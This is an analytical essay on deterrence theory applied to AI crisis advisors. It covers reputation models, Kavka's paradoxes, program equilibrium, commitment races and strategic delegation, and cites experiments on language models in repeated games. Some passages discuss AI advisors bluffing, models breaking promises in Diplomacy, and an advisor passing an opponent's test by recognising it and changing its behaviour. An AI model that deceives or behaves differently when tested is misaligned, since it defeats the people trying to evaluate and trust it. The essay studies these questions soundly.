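Retaliating to build a reputation makes sense only if the deterrence gained outweighs the loss from fighting. Retaliating lowers the defender's payoff by 4 compared with conceding, and each challenger that stays away raises it by 6. The ratio of gain to loss is 1.5, and the simple version of Kreps and Wilson's solution requires it to be above 1. With the nuclear war from the game of chicken, retaliating lowers the payoff by 90 compared with conceding, so the defender would have to survive and deter more than fifteen later challengers to come out ahead. Reputation is therefore a plausible reason to respond to border incidents or harassment at sea, but a poor reason to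 start a nuclear war.

Leaders also have to care about the next crisis. Kreps and Wilson show that a Soft defender gives in to the first attack if it discounts the future heavily enough, which with these payoffs means valuing the next crisis less than 40% as much as the present one. A small chance that the defender is Hard then no longer deters challengers, who stay away only if they think that chance is above 40%. Developers who score an advisor's answers one crisis at a time are in effect training it to give the next crisis no weight.

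An advisor that does take reputation into account will sometimes recommend a fight that the dispute itself doesn't justify, which owners who asked for a non-escalatory advisor would not want. The problem gets worse if the same challenger keeps returning and has its own reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson find that two Soft sides may then fight round after round at a loss, each hoping the other will give up first.

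### When the doubt is exactly zero

If challengers are certain that the defender is Soft, retaliation can't change their minds, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. They will treat it as a fluke, so the defender gains nothing by retaliating and concedes every time.

If the challengers think there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the defender is Hard, a series of eight crises is enough to deter the first challenger. As the series gets longer, the defender's average loss per crisis approaches zero. But if the challengers are certain that the defender is not Hard, it loses 6 in every crisis, however many there are.

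If a developer proved that an advisor would never recommend retaliation, and leaders always followed its advice, opponents could count on restraint. Ordinary safety testing leaves more doubt, but that doubt can support a reputation for retaliating only if it concerns the defender's lasting character, as it does in Kreps and Wilson's model. If an advisor recommends retaliation in 1% of its answers purely through random sampling, opponents can't use one retaliation to predict what it will recommend next time.

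Milgrom and Roberts use a version of the doubt that suits software well. Their established firm always does better in the short run by sharing the market with a newcomer, but its rivals think there is a tiny chance that it follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting. Even as this chance shrinks towards zero, fighting one newcomer still has a real chance of deterring later ones. Fights become very rare because hardly anybody provokes one. They mention a possible real case, the "fighting ships" that shipping companies used early in the twentieth century to undercut newcomers, but admit that it is hard to know whether the companies were trying to deter later ones.

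Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the point that a defender's reputation can survive even if every challenger knows the defender is Soft, provided each is unsure whether the others know. The defender may then still fight to impress the others, so a challenger may stay away to avoid being made an example of. Similarly, a government that secretly steals a copy of an advisor and finds it harmless may still hesitate to challenge the advisor's owner. Publishing a proof of harmlessness removes that hesitation. This is a drawback of openness about safety testing, which is usually a virtue in an AI developer.

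The exact percentages deserve only limited trust. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get almost any result from a long game by cleverly choosing the small initial doubt. In their model, a 1% doubt can be enough to deter, but real opponents may have quite different doubts.

### Restraint that can be provoked

A defender can be peaceful and still retaliate when attacked. The standard example comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments in which programs played this game repeatedly. A simple program called tit-for-tat beat much more elaborate ones. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's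 previous move.

Tit-for-tat never defects first, so it is as gentle as an unconditional cooperator towards anyone who cooperates, but it is much harder to exploit. Suppose each round has a 10% chance of being the last, so a match lasts ten rounds on average. Someone who always defects can expect 50 points against an unconditional cooperator but only 14 against tit-for-tat. Cooperating throughout would earn 30 against either. An opponent that knows it faces tit-for-tat should therefore cooperate, so tit-for-tat becomes safer as opponents become more certain they are facing it.

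Cooperating with an opponent who plays tit-for-tat is the best reply only if the chance of the match ending after each round is below one third. If that chance is 75%, always defecting earns 5.3 points on average, while cooperating earns 4.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested language models in this setting. They ran seven tournaments, most of which mixed two models with ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well in one phase got more copies in the next. The models made nearly 32,000 decisions and gave a written reason for each. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the three main tournaments. Each model started with 2 of the 24 places.

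| Chance of ending after each round | GPT-4o mini: cooperation rate | GPT-4o mini: final places | Gemini 2.5 Flash: cooperation rate | Gemini 2.5 Flash: final places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.6% | 3 | 85.2% | 2 |
| 25% | 87.1% | 2 | 76.8% | 2 |
| 75% | 95.7% | 0 | 2.2% | 16 |

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe GPT-4o mini's cooperativeness as catastrophic in hostile environments. That is accurate for the 75% tournament, but cooperativeness helped the model slightly in the 10% tournament. They ran each tournament only once, with small models that are now old.

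In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini never defected first, and it usually retaliated when an opponent exploited it and the match continued. But most matches ended after a single move, so its opponents rarely faced retaliation. Tit-for-tat died out in the same tournament, presumably for the same reason. Restraint backed by a willingness to retaliate protects a player only if there is a later round in which to do so, and a state facing a disarming first strike may be unable to retaliate.

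Forgiveness did less harm when the other players were more cooperative. In a tournament of three language models, a program that tried to infer its opponents' strategies, and a random player, Claude 3 Haiku returned to cooperation 63% of the time after an opponent exploited it, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini. Yet Claude went from four places to five, while GPT-4o mini fell to three. All three models cooperated on more than 92% of their moves, so forgiving players were rarely exploited.

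The prisoner's dilemma makes retaliation look easier than it is. A player facing a defector gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so punishing the defector immediately raises the player's own payoff. In the deterrence game, punishing the challenger lowers the defender's payoff by 4. Playing tit-for-tat well shows that a model can recognise exploitation and stop cooperating, but not that it would accept a loss to punish someone.

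### Agents that punish at a cost

An older experiment built that willingness into its agents. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, studied a game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe and make non-binding agreements. The agents used neural networks trained on human games and then improved by reinforcement learning, not language models, and they negotiated by proposing formal contracts about the next turn.

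Agents that could negotiate beat agents that couldn't, but those that always kept their contracts were easy to exploit. A "deviator" agent, which looked for its most profitable move assuming that its partners would keep their word, won two to three times as often as the contract-keeping agents.

Kramár and colleagues then gave the honest agents two kinds of defence. Some refused to deal with anyone who had broken a contract. Others, the sanctioning agents, responded to a breach by choosing moves that maximised their own estimated chance of winning minus the offender's, so they would accept a worse position if it hurt the offender enough. Sanctioning worked better. When most of the players were sanctioning agents, deviators won less often than the sanctioning agents did. The sanctioning agents never broke a contract themselves, so honest players had nothing to fear from them.

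The researchers also tuned a deviator to beat six sanctioning agents. It kept 99.8% of its contracts. In the few games where it broke one, it did so around turn 82 of about 101, when the gain was large and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. It won only 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents. The last challengers in the chain-store game are similarly hard to deter because a late attack leaves little time for punishment to matter.

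This is probably the most encouraging result for anyone who wants an AI that is both peaceful and hard to exploit. But the agents were willing to punish because their designers had changed what they valued, which amounts to making them Hard. Kramár and colleagues warn that this willingness isn't completely stable, because agents lose a lot by punishing when many players cheat, and agents that kept learning might stop doing it. An advisor trained to minimise harm would have the same reason to avoid punishing from the start.

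### Do opponents really take advantage?

People sometimes exploit cooperative machines more readily than cooperative people. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared how 600 people in Japan and 604 in the United States played one-shot games for small sums. In one game, a player whose partner has already trusted them can give both players 70 points or keep 100 and leave the partner with nothing. The Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, and felt bad about exploiting humans but not machines. The Japanese participants cooperated equally with both and felt much the same about exploiting either.

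Opponents, then, don't exploit known cooperativeness everywhere. Their scruples also matter, at least when the stakes are a dollar or two. In a crisis, exploiting an AI advisor would harm the people it works for. An opponent might feel differently about harming them than about exploiting a machine, but it would be unwise to plan on that.

Language models vary in how often they defect, even when the incentive to defect stays the same. In a preliminary experiment in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025), a model playing against an opponent that always cooperated settled into one of two patterns, defecting either about 20% or about 80% of the time. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) finds that telling models how similar their opponent is to them can induce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, presumably because a similar opponent is likely to make the same choice,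 which leaves less to gain from defecting. But the effect differs drastically from model to model.

Many models behave in ways an opponent could exploit. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), humans cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner, but only 29% of the time when partners kept changing and there was less opportunity for payback. Most of the models didn't make this adjustment, and Qwen cooperated in every round in both conditions. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), model negotiators correctly worked out what the other side wanted and moved their offers towards it, but usually got little or nothing in return. An advisor that understands an opponent well may still recommend giving things away.

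Training may also push models towards doing nothing. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) cites earlier experiments on models fine-tuned with human feedback. These models had an omission bias (a preference for harm caused by inaction over harm caused by action) of 45 percentage points, compared with 5 in people. An advisor with this bias would tend to favour conceding after an attack, even when retaliating would do no more harm.

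A trusting model doesn't necessarily learn from being exploited. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick play six games in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, every model made a private plan, announced an intention and then acted. Some models treated announcements as commitments, others as non-binding. In groups that mixed different models, payoff gaps appeared in the first round and remained in the last. GPT-5.2 also lost ground through predictable restraint in Payne's nuclear crisis simulations, which a later section covers.

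Broken promises are common enough that an honest model needs some protection from them. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), language models talked freely while playing Diplomacy, and other models judged whether they kept their word. Depending on the model, players broke an average of 35% to 51% of their promises.

However, opponents may find it difficult to learn a model's disposition well enough to count on it. Claude Opus 4.6 honoured every announcement in one of Shi and colleagues' games and broke 62% of its announcements in another. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports that cooperative disposition differs by a factor of 48 between providers and is unstable from one generation of models to the next, so intelligence about last year's advisor may be badly out of date. This unpredictability protects the owners of a gentle advisor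 a little, but also makes it harder for them to know what their own advisor would do.

Opponents who can read the advisor's rules don't have to guess when it will show restraint. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) examines games in which each player submits a computer program that can inspect the other player's program before choosing a move. If a program always cooperates, any opponent can check for this and defect. But a program can also make its cooperation depend on what the other program's code says. The language models in the study wrote programs that analysed their opponents' code and adapted to it.

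An advisor can be readable and still deter attacks, because an opponent can read a rule to retaliate as easily as a rule to concede. If the opponent believes that the advisor's owners will let the advisor retaliate, *p* rises to nearly 1 and the opponent doesn't attack. Deterrence requires the rule to retaliate to remain in force after an attack, when following it would only add to the harm.

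## Whether a peaceful agent can sincerely intend to retaliate

A programmer can easily write a rule that stays in force after an attack, but an agent that decides by weighing reasons may be unable to adopt one. During the Cold War, philosophers asked whether a good person could sincerely intend a nuclear retaliation that they would have every reason not to carry out.

### Kavka's paradoxes

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, described what he called a Special Deterrent Situation. A defender is in one if it correctly believes four things:

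- To prevent a terrible and unjust attack, it probably has to intend to harm innocent people if the attack comes.
- That intention would very probably prevent the attack.
- The retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less.
- If the attack came anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

His example is a nuclear superpower that expects spies or leaks to expose any bluff. He adds a moral assumption: when an enormous amount of harm is at stake, one should do whatever has the best expected consequences. To make this easier to accept, he limits it to cases where people would otherwise suffer serious injustice, and where acting carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. The argument then runs as follows:

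1. Retaliating would be wrong, by the last of the four conditions.
2. Intending to retaliate would very probably prevent a catastrophe, with only a small risk of having to do it.
3. By the moral assumption, it is therefore right to form the intention.
4. A rational and morally good agent does not intend something it sees conclusive reasons against, so it cannot form the intention.
5. It can do the right thing only by making itself morally worse, for instance through a re-education programme that leaves it preferring revenge to innocent lives. It would be right to try.

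Kavka calls such an agent "a captive in the prison of his own virtue".

The argument is strong through step 3. The two-move game fits his conditions only loosely, because retaliation there does more harm than the attack, but it shows how to weigh the options. Suppose the intention fails to stop an attack with probability *f*. The defender then loses 10*f* on average, compared with 6 if it makes no threat, so it should form the intention if *f* is below 60%. An impartial agent would add up both sides' payoffs, so that conceding loses 2 and retaliating loses 16. It therefore needs a much more dependable threat than a selfish agent does, with *f* below 12.5%.

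The philosopher Anthony Kenny rejected step 3 and held that intending such a retaliation is itself wrong. Kavka replied that we usually judge an intention by the act it leads to, but a deterrent intention works by influencing someone else, and if it succeeds, the act never happens.

Step 4 applies only to agents whose intentions follow from their reasons. A vengeful person could form the intention, and a machine that retaliates automatically doesn't need one. Kavka says a defender might hand the decision to either of these, or to the defender's own corrupted future self. Kavka's good agent would struggle to corrupt itself, but developers can make that change to an AI advisor by retraining it.

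He also considers an agent already corrupt enough to retaliate, and concludes that it might be wrong for the agent to reform. Similarly, a government whose advisor would recommend retaliation might do harm by replacing that advisor with a model less willing to recommend it, but only if opponents would learn of the replacement and attack because of it.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) explains why it would be difficult for a good agent to form the intention to retaliate while it is useful and drop it after an attack. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account by morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

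You would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin can't change that. You know tonight that you will have no reason to drink it, so you can't sincerely intend to. If you plan to form the intention and then change your mind, you don't have the intention. The contract also rules out tricks such as hypnosis or hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink. Kavka concludes that reasons limit what we can intend, just as evidence limits what we can believe.

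A defender that plans to threaten now and reconsider later is in the same position. An AI may be even worse off. The scanner detects only what you intend at midnight, but an opponent with a working copy of an AI advisor could run it through a simulated attack and see what it recommends afterwards. If the advisor would change its mind, the opponent would find out, even if nothing in the advisor's earlier reasoning showed it.

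### Is it rational to carry out the threat?

The philosopher David Gauthier agreed that one can rationally intend only what it would be rational to do, but he drew the opposite conclusion. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) reconstructs Gauthier's 1984 argument, in which intending to retaliate is rational because it has the best expected consequences, and retaliating is therefore rational too, even after deterrence has failed. Gauthier had in mind an agent that chooses the most useful disposition and then acts on it, without asking at each moment which act is best.

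The most useful disposition changes once an attack has happened. A disposition to retaliate gives the defender 0 instead of −6 before an attack, but −10 instead of −6 after one. MacIntosh credits Mark Vorobej with the objection that an agent that chooses its dispositions by their consequences should choose again after an attack, and that it can't sincerely threaten to retaliate because it foresees this. Gauthier would answer that nobody would fear an agent that chose again. That is a good reason to want to be unable to reconsider, but it doesn't show that reconsidering would be a mistake. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour similarly think Gauthier's calculation is sensible only if a prior commitment guarantees that the defender will carry out the threat.

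Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, sided with Kavka. He argued that forming the intention to retaliate and actually retaliating are different acts, so the first can be right and the second wrong. He considered someone who has formed the intention a mixture of good and evil, and saw no need for a single verdict on them. This seems to answer Gauthier, but it doesn't explain how a good agent could acquire the intention. In a footnote, Lewis accepted that to implant an intention in yourself, you would have to implant a desire to act on it, which might not fit with your other desires.

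Gauthier later withdrew part of his view. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he proposed that it is rational to honour a commitment only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made it. He would still drink the toxin, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. But retaliating in the two-move game does not meet this condition, because the defender ends up with −10 and would have had −6 without the threat.

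Gauthier made an exception for threats that belong to a wider policy. Each attack the policy prevents spares the defender a loss of 6, and each retaliation adds a loss of 4, so one prevented attack can justify one retaliation. Gauthier also counts past benefits, so on his account, unlike in Kreps and Wilson's model, it could be rational to fight even in the last crisis of a series. Vorobej's objection seems to apply here too, since the defender would keep those benefits even if it dropped the policy now. Gauthier concluded that a rational agent can't sincerely make what he calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring utter disaster on the agent if it failed, because no policy can justify it.

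MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, points out that people who want to reduce the chance of massive harm can't deter it, precisely because they are averse to harm. He proposes that an agent should change its aims if this would serve its present ones. Once it wants to retaliate against attackers, it can rationally intend to. People can rarely change their aims at will, but developers do something close to changing a model's aims whenever they train it. However, an advisor that values retaliation for its own sake might recommend more of it than deterrence needs, or recommend it after a false alarm.

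Lewis thought that real nuclear deterrence avoids the paradox. After a large attack, a commander would not know how much of the country had survived, how many weapons the enemy had left, or whether a counterattack would help to end the war. The commander therefore could not know that retaliation would be useless. Leaders could plan to decide after an attack, and to retaliate only if it seemed right then. With an arsenal like America's, the possibility of retaliation would be frightening enough to deter the enemy.

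Developers could give an advisor the same instruction. If retaliating would spare the defender more than 4 in further losses, perhaps by destroying missiles the enemy has not yet fired, then retaliating is better than conceding, and the threat becomes a warning. But Lewis also relied on the enemy not knowing exactly what the Americans intended. An opponent that could test the advisor might find an attack after which the advisor would judge retaliation useless, such as one that leaves no missiles to destroy, and choose that attack.

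### Why an inspectable agent cannot bluff

In MacIntosh's version of the problem, the enemy can see the defender's character, so the defender cannot bluff. Such transparency is unusual among people but could be common among AI systems. The table shows the defender's payoff in the two-move game, assuming that leaders follow the advisor and that an opponent who cannot inspect the advisor believes what the leaders announce.

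| Advice after an attack | Announced policy | Payoff without inspection | Payoff with inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concede | Concede | −6 | −6 |
| Concede | Retaliate | 0 | −6 |
| Retaliate | Retaliate | 0 | 0 |

Honesty and harmlessness conflict in the middle row. If the opponent will believe a bluff, bluffing is the least harmful policy. It prevents the attack, and if it fails, the defender concedes instead of retaliating. An honest advisor can't take part in the bluff, so a developer who wants both qualities has to decide which matters more.

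If an opponent can inspect the advisor, the defender gains nothing by lying about whether it would retaliate. But it must now either have a real policy of retaliation or go without the threat. The aim of avoiding harm then counts both for and against that policy, because it prevents the attack but does the most damage if an attack comes anyway. Refusing to discuss the policy is honest, but it doesn't help against an opponent that can run the advisor and see what it does.

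A poor test may help a bluffer. Suppose a challenger thinks there is a 30% chance that the threat is real, which is too low to deter it. It then runs a test that real retaliators always pass and bluffers pass half the time. After a pass, its estimate rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or about 46%, which is enough to deter it. The test gives the bluffer an even chance of avoiding an attack that would otherwise have been certain. Careful opponents will therefore want tests that an advisor can't pass by recognising them and changing its behaviour.

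### Programs that read each other

Inspection can also make a sincere threat believable. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium for games between programs that can read each other's code. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) formally defines such a game for the prisoner's dilemma. A pair of programs is in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

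A program called CliqueBot cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise defects. With the payoffs used earlier, a player facing CliqueBot gets 3 by submitting a copy and at most 1 by submitting anything else. Two CliqueBots are therefore in equilibrium, although mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the ordinary one-shot game. But the identity test is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that two such agents will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python.

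Other programs base their choice on what their opponent would do. Some search for a proof that it would cooperate. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. If the probability of cooperating outright is 5%, the chain is about twenty levels deep on average.

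The deterrence game needs something simpler, because the defender sees the challenger's move before choosing its own:

```
defender(challenger_move):
    if challenger_move == "attack":
        return "retaliate"
    else:
        return "hold back"
```

A challenger that reads this program stays at home, because that gives it 0 and attacking would give it −6. The defender also gets 0, its best possible result, so it has no reason to submit a different program. The challenger can also see from the code that the program never strikes first, which reassures it. The code shows how the program would respond to an attack even if nobody has ever attacked, which an advisor's peacetime record cannot show.

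Unlike the defender in the original game, the program can't switch to a different response after an attack, as long as its owners can't replace it or ignore its output. The challenger therefore has to check that the code it has read is the code in use, and that leaders will let it run.

If the challenger trusts the program's random number generator, the program doesn't have to retaliate every time. A 45% chance of retaliation makes an attack worth −0.5 on average to the challenger, which is enough to deter one. If an attack happens by mistake, the defender loses 7.8 on average, compared with 10 if retaliation were certain.

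A language model has no such short rule for an opponent to read. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models to interpret an opponent's code approximately, without formal proofs. But when the advisor is a language model, an opponent would probably have to rely on running the same model, if it can get access to it (see the next section).

Readable code doesn't guarantee a peaceful outcome either. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) summarises Tennenholtz's result that program equilibria can produce any outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure for itself. In the two-move game, the challenger can secure 0 by staying at home, and the defender can secure −6 by conceding. Both peace and a successful attack meet this condition. For example, a challenger's program that always attacks and a defender's program that always concedes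 are in equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) likewise finds that mutual defection remains an equilibrium when programs play the prisoner's dilemma.

### Commitment races

The outcome may therefore depend on who commits first. The challenger does best not to attack if the defender has already committed to retaliate, while the defender does best to concede if the challenger has already committed to attack. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) warns that agents in this position will want to commit as early as possible, and that hasty commitments can end in disaster.

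Suppose each side must decide whether to bind itself before it can see what the other has done, and a side that waits gives the other time to go first. Waiting then leaves the challenger with 0 and the defender with −6. If each thinks there is a 35% chance that the other has already bound itself, the calculations are:

- The challenger expects 0.65 × 4 − 0.35 × 6 = 0.5 from binding itself to attack, which is better than 0.
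- The defender expects 0.35 × (−10) = −3.5 from binding itself to retaliate, which is better than −6.

If both sides bind themselves, the challenger attacks and the defender retaliates. In the game of chicken, each side would lose 96. This can happen even if both sides are rational, and being able to read each other's code doesn't help if both commit before reading it. A side may avoid reading the other's code because it would have to give way if it found that the other had committed first.

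Kokotajlo was writing about "consequentialists", meaning agents that don't care whether their present options result from somebody's past malice. An advisor that minimises harm from now on fits this description. It will concede to any challenger that binds itself first, which gives challengers a reason to do so. An advisor that refused to reward this would give them less reason, but it would have to accept a fight with any challenger that had already bound itself.

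An online essay, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), argued that a superintelligent AI could escape the problem by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitments, so that the opponent's commitments could not influence it. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the proposal could keep a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. The overlap would be small if two states had each committed to taking 55% of a disputed territory, but not if each had committed to taking all of it.

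Commitments could also depend on each other. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes a 2010 proposal by Kalai and colleagues in which each agent makes its commitment conditional on the others' commitments, or declines to commit. If both sides submit their conditions at the same time, neither gains by rushing to commit first. Rival governments would first have to agree on when to submit, and each would have to trust that the other had not already committed in secret. A defender could instead make an exception for challengers that committed before they could have read its rule, but this would give challengers a reason not to read it.

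DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) applied conditional commitment to private information. In their proposal, an agent can disclose what it knows only if the other agent's program meets certain requirements. A state that can tolerate only a little risk normally hides this, because an opponent would use the information to demand more. It could safely reveal its limit to a program that was bound not to exploit it. This could prevent crises in which the two sides risk war only because neither knows how much risk the other will tolerate. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* objects that the method requires agents to reveal their source code, which may be impractical. Military rivals would have more reason than most to refuse, since the code could also expose weaknesses in their planning. Disclosure would also come too late to stop a challenger that had already bound itself to attack.

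## Advisor, delegate or automatic launcher: whose restraint the opponent sees

An AI advisor that never recommends retaliation does not weaken deterrence if the opponent expects leaders to ignore its advice. Most of the examples so far assumed that leaders do whatever the AI suggests, which is the case where such an advisor would weaken deterrence most. The advisor's influence depends on how much of the decision leaders have delegated to it, and the opponent can react only to what it sees or guesses about that delegation.

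### How far leaders can follow a dovish advisor

Suppose an advisor never recommends retaliation. After an attack, leaders follow its advice with probability *q* and otherwise decide for themselves, in which case they retaliate with probability 0.7. The overall chance of retaliation is therefore 0.7(1 − *q*). To deter the challenger in the two-move game, this chance has to be above 0.4, so *q* has to be below 1 − 0.4/0.7, or about 0.43.

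The table shows how this limit changes with the leaders' own resolve. The middle column uses the original payoffs, and the last column uses those from the nuclear crisis, in which the challenger would lose 96 and the retaliation threshold is only 4%.

| Chance that leaders would retaliate if left to themselves | Highest *q* that still deters, 40% threshold | Highest *q* that still deters, 4% threshold |
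|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56% | 96% |
| 70% | 43% | 94% |
| 45% | 11% | 91% |
| 5% | none | 20% |

The bottom row is probably the most realistic for a nuclear crisis, since few leaders would be 70% likely to choose a war in which they lost 96. A government whose threats are already barely credible can't rely much on a dovish advisor.

The opponent has to guess *q*, and only its average guess matters because the probability of retaliation falls linearly as *q* rises. If it thinks leaders are equally likely to always follow the advisor or never follow it, its average guess is 50%, so it expects retaliation with a probability of 35% and attacks. Leaders who ignore their AI can therefore still invite an attack by seeming to depend on it. Publicly overruling the advisor in small crises would help correct this impression, though it would be foolish to reject good advice just to look independent.

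### What leaders learn from a biased advisor

Leaders also want to learn from an advisor, and a known bias can be useful for this. *The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) asked how a rational decision-maker should use advice from imperfect sources. Its reasoning applies well to an AI trained to dislike force.

Suppose a government faces 1,000 threats, of which 200 are severe and 800 are mild. A dovish advisor that recommends force in 40% of the severe cases and 2% of the mild ones would do so 96 times, and the threat would be severe in 80 of those cases (83%). A hawkish advisor that recommends force in 95% of the severe cases and 60% of the mild ones would do so 670 times, and the threat would be severe in 190 of those cases (28%).

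| Advisor | Chance that the threat is severe after a call for force | Chance that it is severe after advice against force |
|---|---|---|
| Dovish | 83% | 13% |
| Hawkish | 28% | 3% |
| Never recommends force | (never happens) | 20% |

How useful each advisor is depends on what leaders would do without it. Leaders who use force only when a threat is more likely to be severe than mild would hold back at a 20% chance of a severe threat. The dovish advisor would persuade them to use force in 96 crises out of a thousand, while the hawkish advisor would never change their decision. More nervous leaders, who use force whenever the chance of a severe threat exceeds 10%, would use force whatever the dovish advisor recommended, because even its advice against force leaves the chance at 13%, but the hawkish advisor's advice against force would stop them.

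In both cases the more useful advisor shares the leaders' initial leaning. Calvert concluded that rational decision-makers should sometimes seek advice from sources that lean their way, even if biased advice is no easier to get than neutral advice and has no value in itself. Myers (1998) applied this to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased advisor is especially valuable to leaders who will have to answer for their mistakes.

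If an advisor never recommends force, its recommendation can't help leaders recognize the rare threat that is severe enough to call for force, because that recommendation is the same in every case. If the chance of a severe threat was 20% before leaders asked, it is still 20% afterwards. The advisor might still provide useful facts or suggest diplomatic options.

Extreme reluctance alone would not have this effect. Suppose further training makes the dovish advisor a hundred times less willing to recommend force, so that it does so in 0.4% of severe cases and 0.02% of mild ones. The ratio is still twenty to one, so a call for force still implies an 83% chance that the threat is severe. But language models also produce some answers more or less at random. If random errors add half a percentage point to both rates, that chance falls to 30%. Developers who want an advisor's calls for force to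 be informative therefore have to keep it willing enough to recommend force in severe cases that those calls well outnumber its random errors.

The moderately dovish advisor also does less harm to deterrence. If leaders always followed it, a challenger planning a severe attack would face a 40% chance of retaliation, which is exactly the threshold in the two-move game. The advisor would deter the attack if it were slightly more willing to recommend force in severe cases. A mild provocation would carry only a 2% chance of retaliation, so a challenger might try to make its attack look mild.

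These calculations assume that the advisor reports its honest judgement. In other models, advisors can withhold information. In *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007), the advisor wants the same things as the decision-maker but starts with different beliefs. A larger difference of opinion gives the advisor more reason to gather information but also leads it to disclose less of what it finds. The decision-maker still does best by choosing an advisor with at least some difference of opinion. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) considers a leader who can consult a loyal but less informed advisor and a better-informed but more biased one. As the better-informed advisor's bias grows, the leader may stop consulting the loyal one to keep the better-informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader eventually drops the better-informed advisor.

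A government choosing between a trusted aide and a very well-informed AI could face the same choice. An AI that dislikes force would not necessarily hide evidence. If it openly says "the threat is severe, but I advise against force", it has told leaders most of what they need, even if it always gives that advice. But if it plays down the threat to prevent a war, it leaves them worse off than an advisor with no opinion would.

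### Appointing a delegate with different goals

An opponent facing a delegate cares more about the delegate's preferences than about its owner's, which can work to the owner's advantage. Economists use the term "strategic delegation" for appointing someone with different goals from one's own to change what a rival does. John Vickers analysed it in 1985, and *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) studied competing owners who write contracts for their managers.

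Suppose two firms make the same product. The price is 15 minus their total output, and each unit costs 3 to make. If both firms maximise profit, each makes 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose one owner hires a manager, pays them according to sales revenue and shows the rival the contract. The manager doesn't care about production costs, so they make 6 units. The rival's best response is to cut its output to 3. Hiring someone who isn't trying to maximise profit has raised the first owner's profit from 16 to 18.

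The rival earns only 9, and could earn 10 by hiring the same kind of manager. Each firm would then make 5 units and earn 10, when each could have earned 16 without managers. Similarly, two governments could both end up worse off if each appoints a more aggressive delegate.

A less aggressive delegate is sometimes the better choice. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms with somewhat different products compete on price, owners want managers who care less about extra sales than the owners do. A manager who visibly won't start a price war gives the rival less reason to cut its own prices. Similarly, a restrained AI delegate might give the opponent less reason to arm in a crisis where each side is arming mainly out of fear of the other.

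In the two-move game, a defender that would concede if it decided for itself wants a delegate that prefers to retaliate. Such a delegate would deter the attack and give the defender 0 instead of −6. A harm-averse delegate, however, makes even a resolute government behave like a Soft defender.

Leaders' power to take the decision back from a delegate helps deterrence when the delegate is gentler than they are and harms it when the delegate is tougher. Suppose a gentle delegate would always concede, but leaders who took back control would retaliate 70% of the time. The defender can still deter an attack if the opponent thinks there is at least a 57% chance that leaders would take control. But if the defender appointed a tough delegate because its leaders are known to be soft, the threat is weaker because the opponent will expect them to take back control as soon as an attack has happened.

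### Secret contracts and imperfect spies

Strategic delegation works most simply as a commitment when the rival can see the contract. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that a contract the rival can't see can't change the set of Nash equilibrium outcomes if, among other conditions, everyone knows that the owner could write a contract that makes the agent serve the owner perfectly. The owner can then privately give the agent whichever instructions suit the owner best, whatever the rival believes. Katz also showed that unseen contracts can matter when these conditions don't hold.

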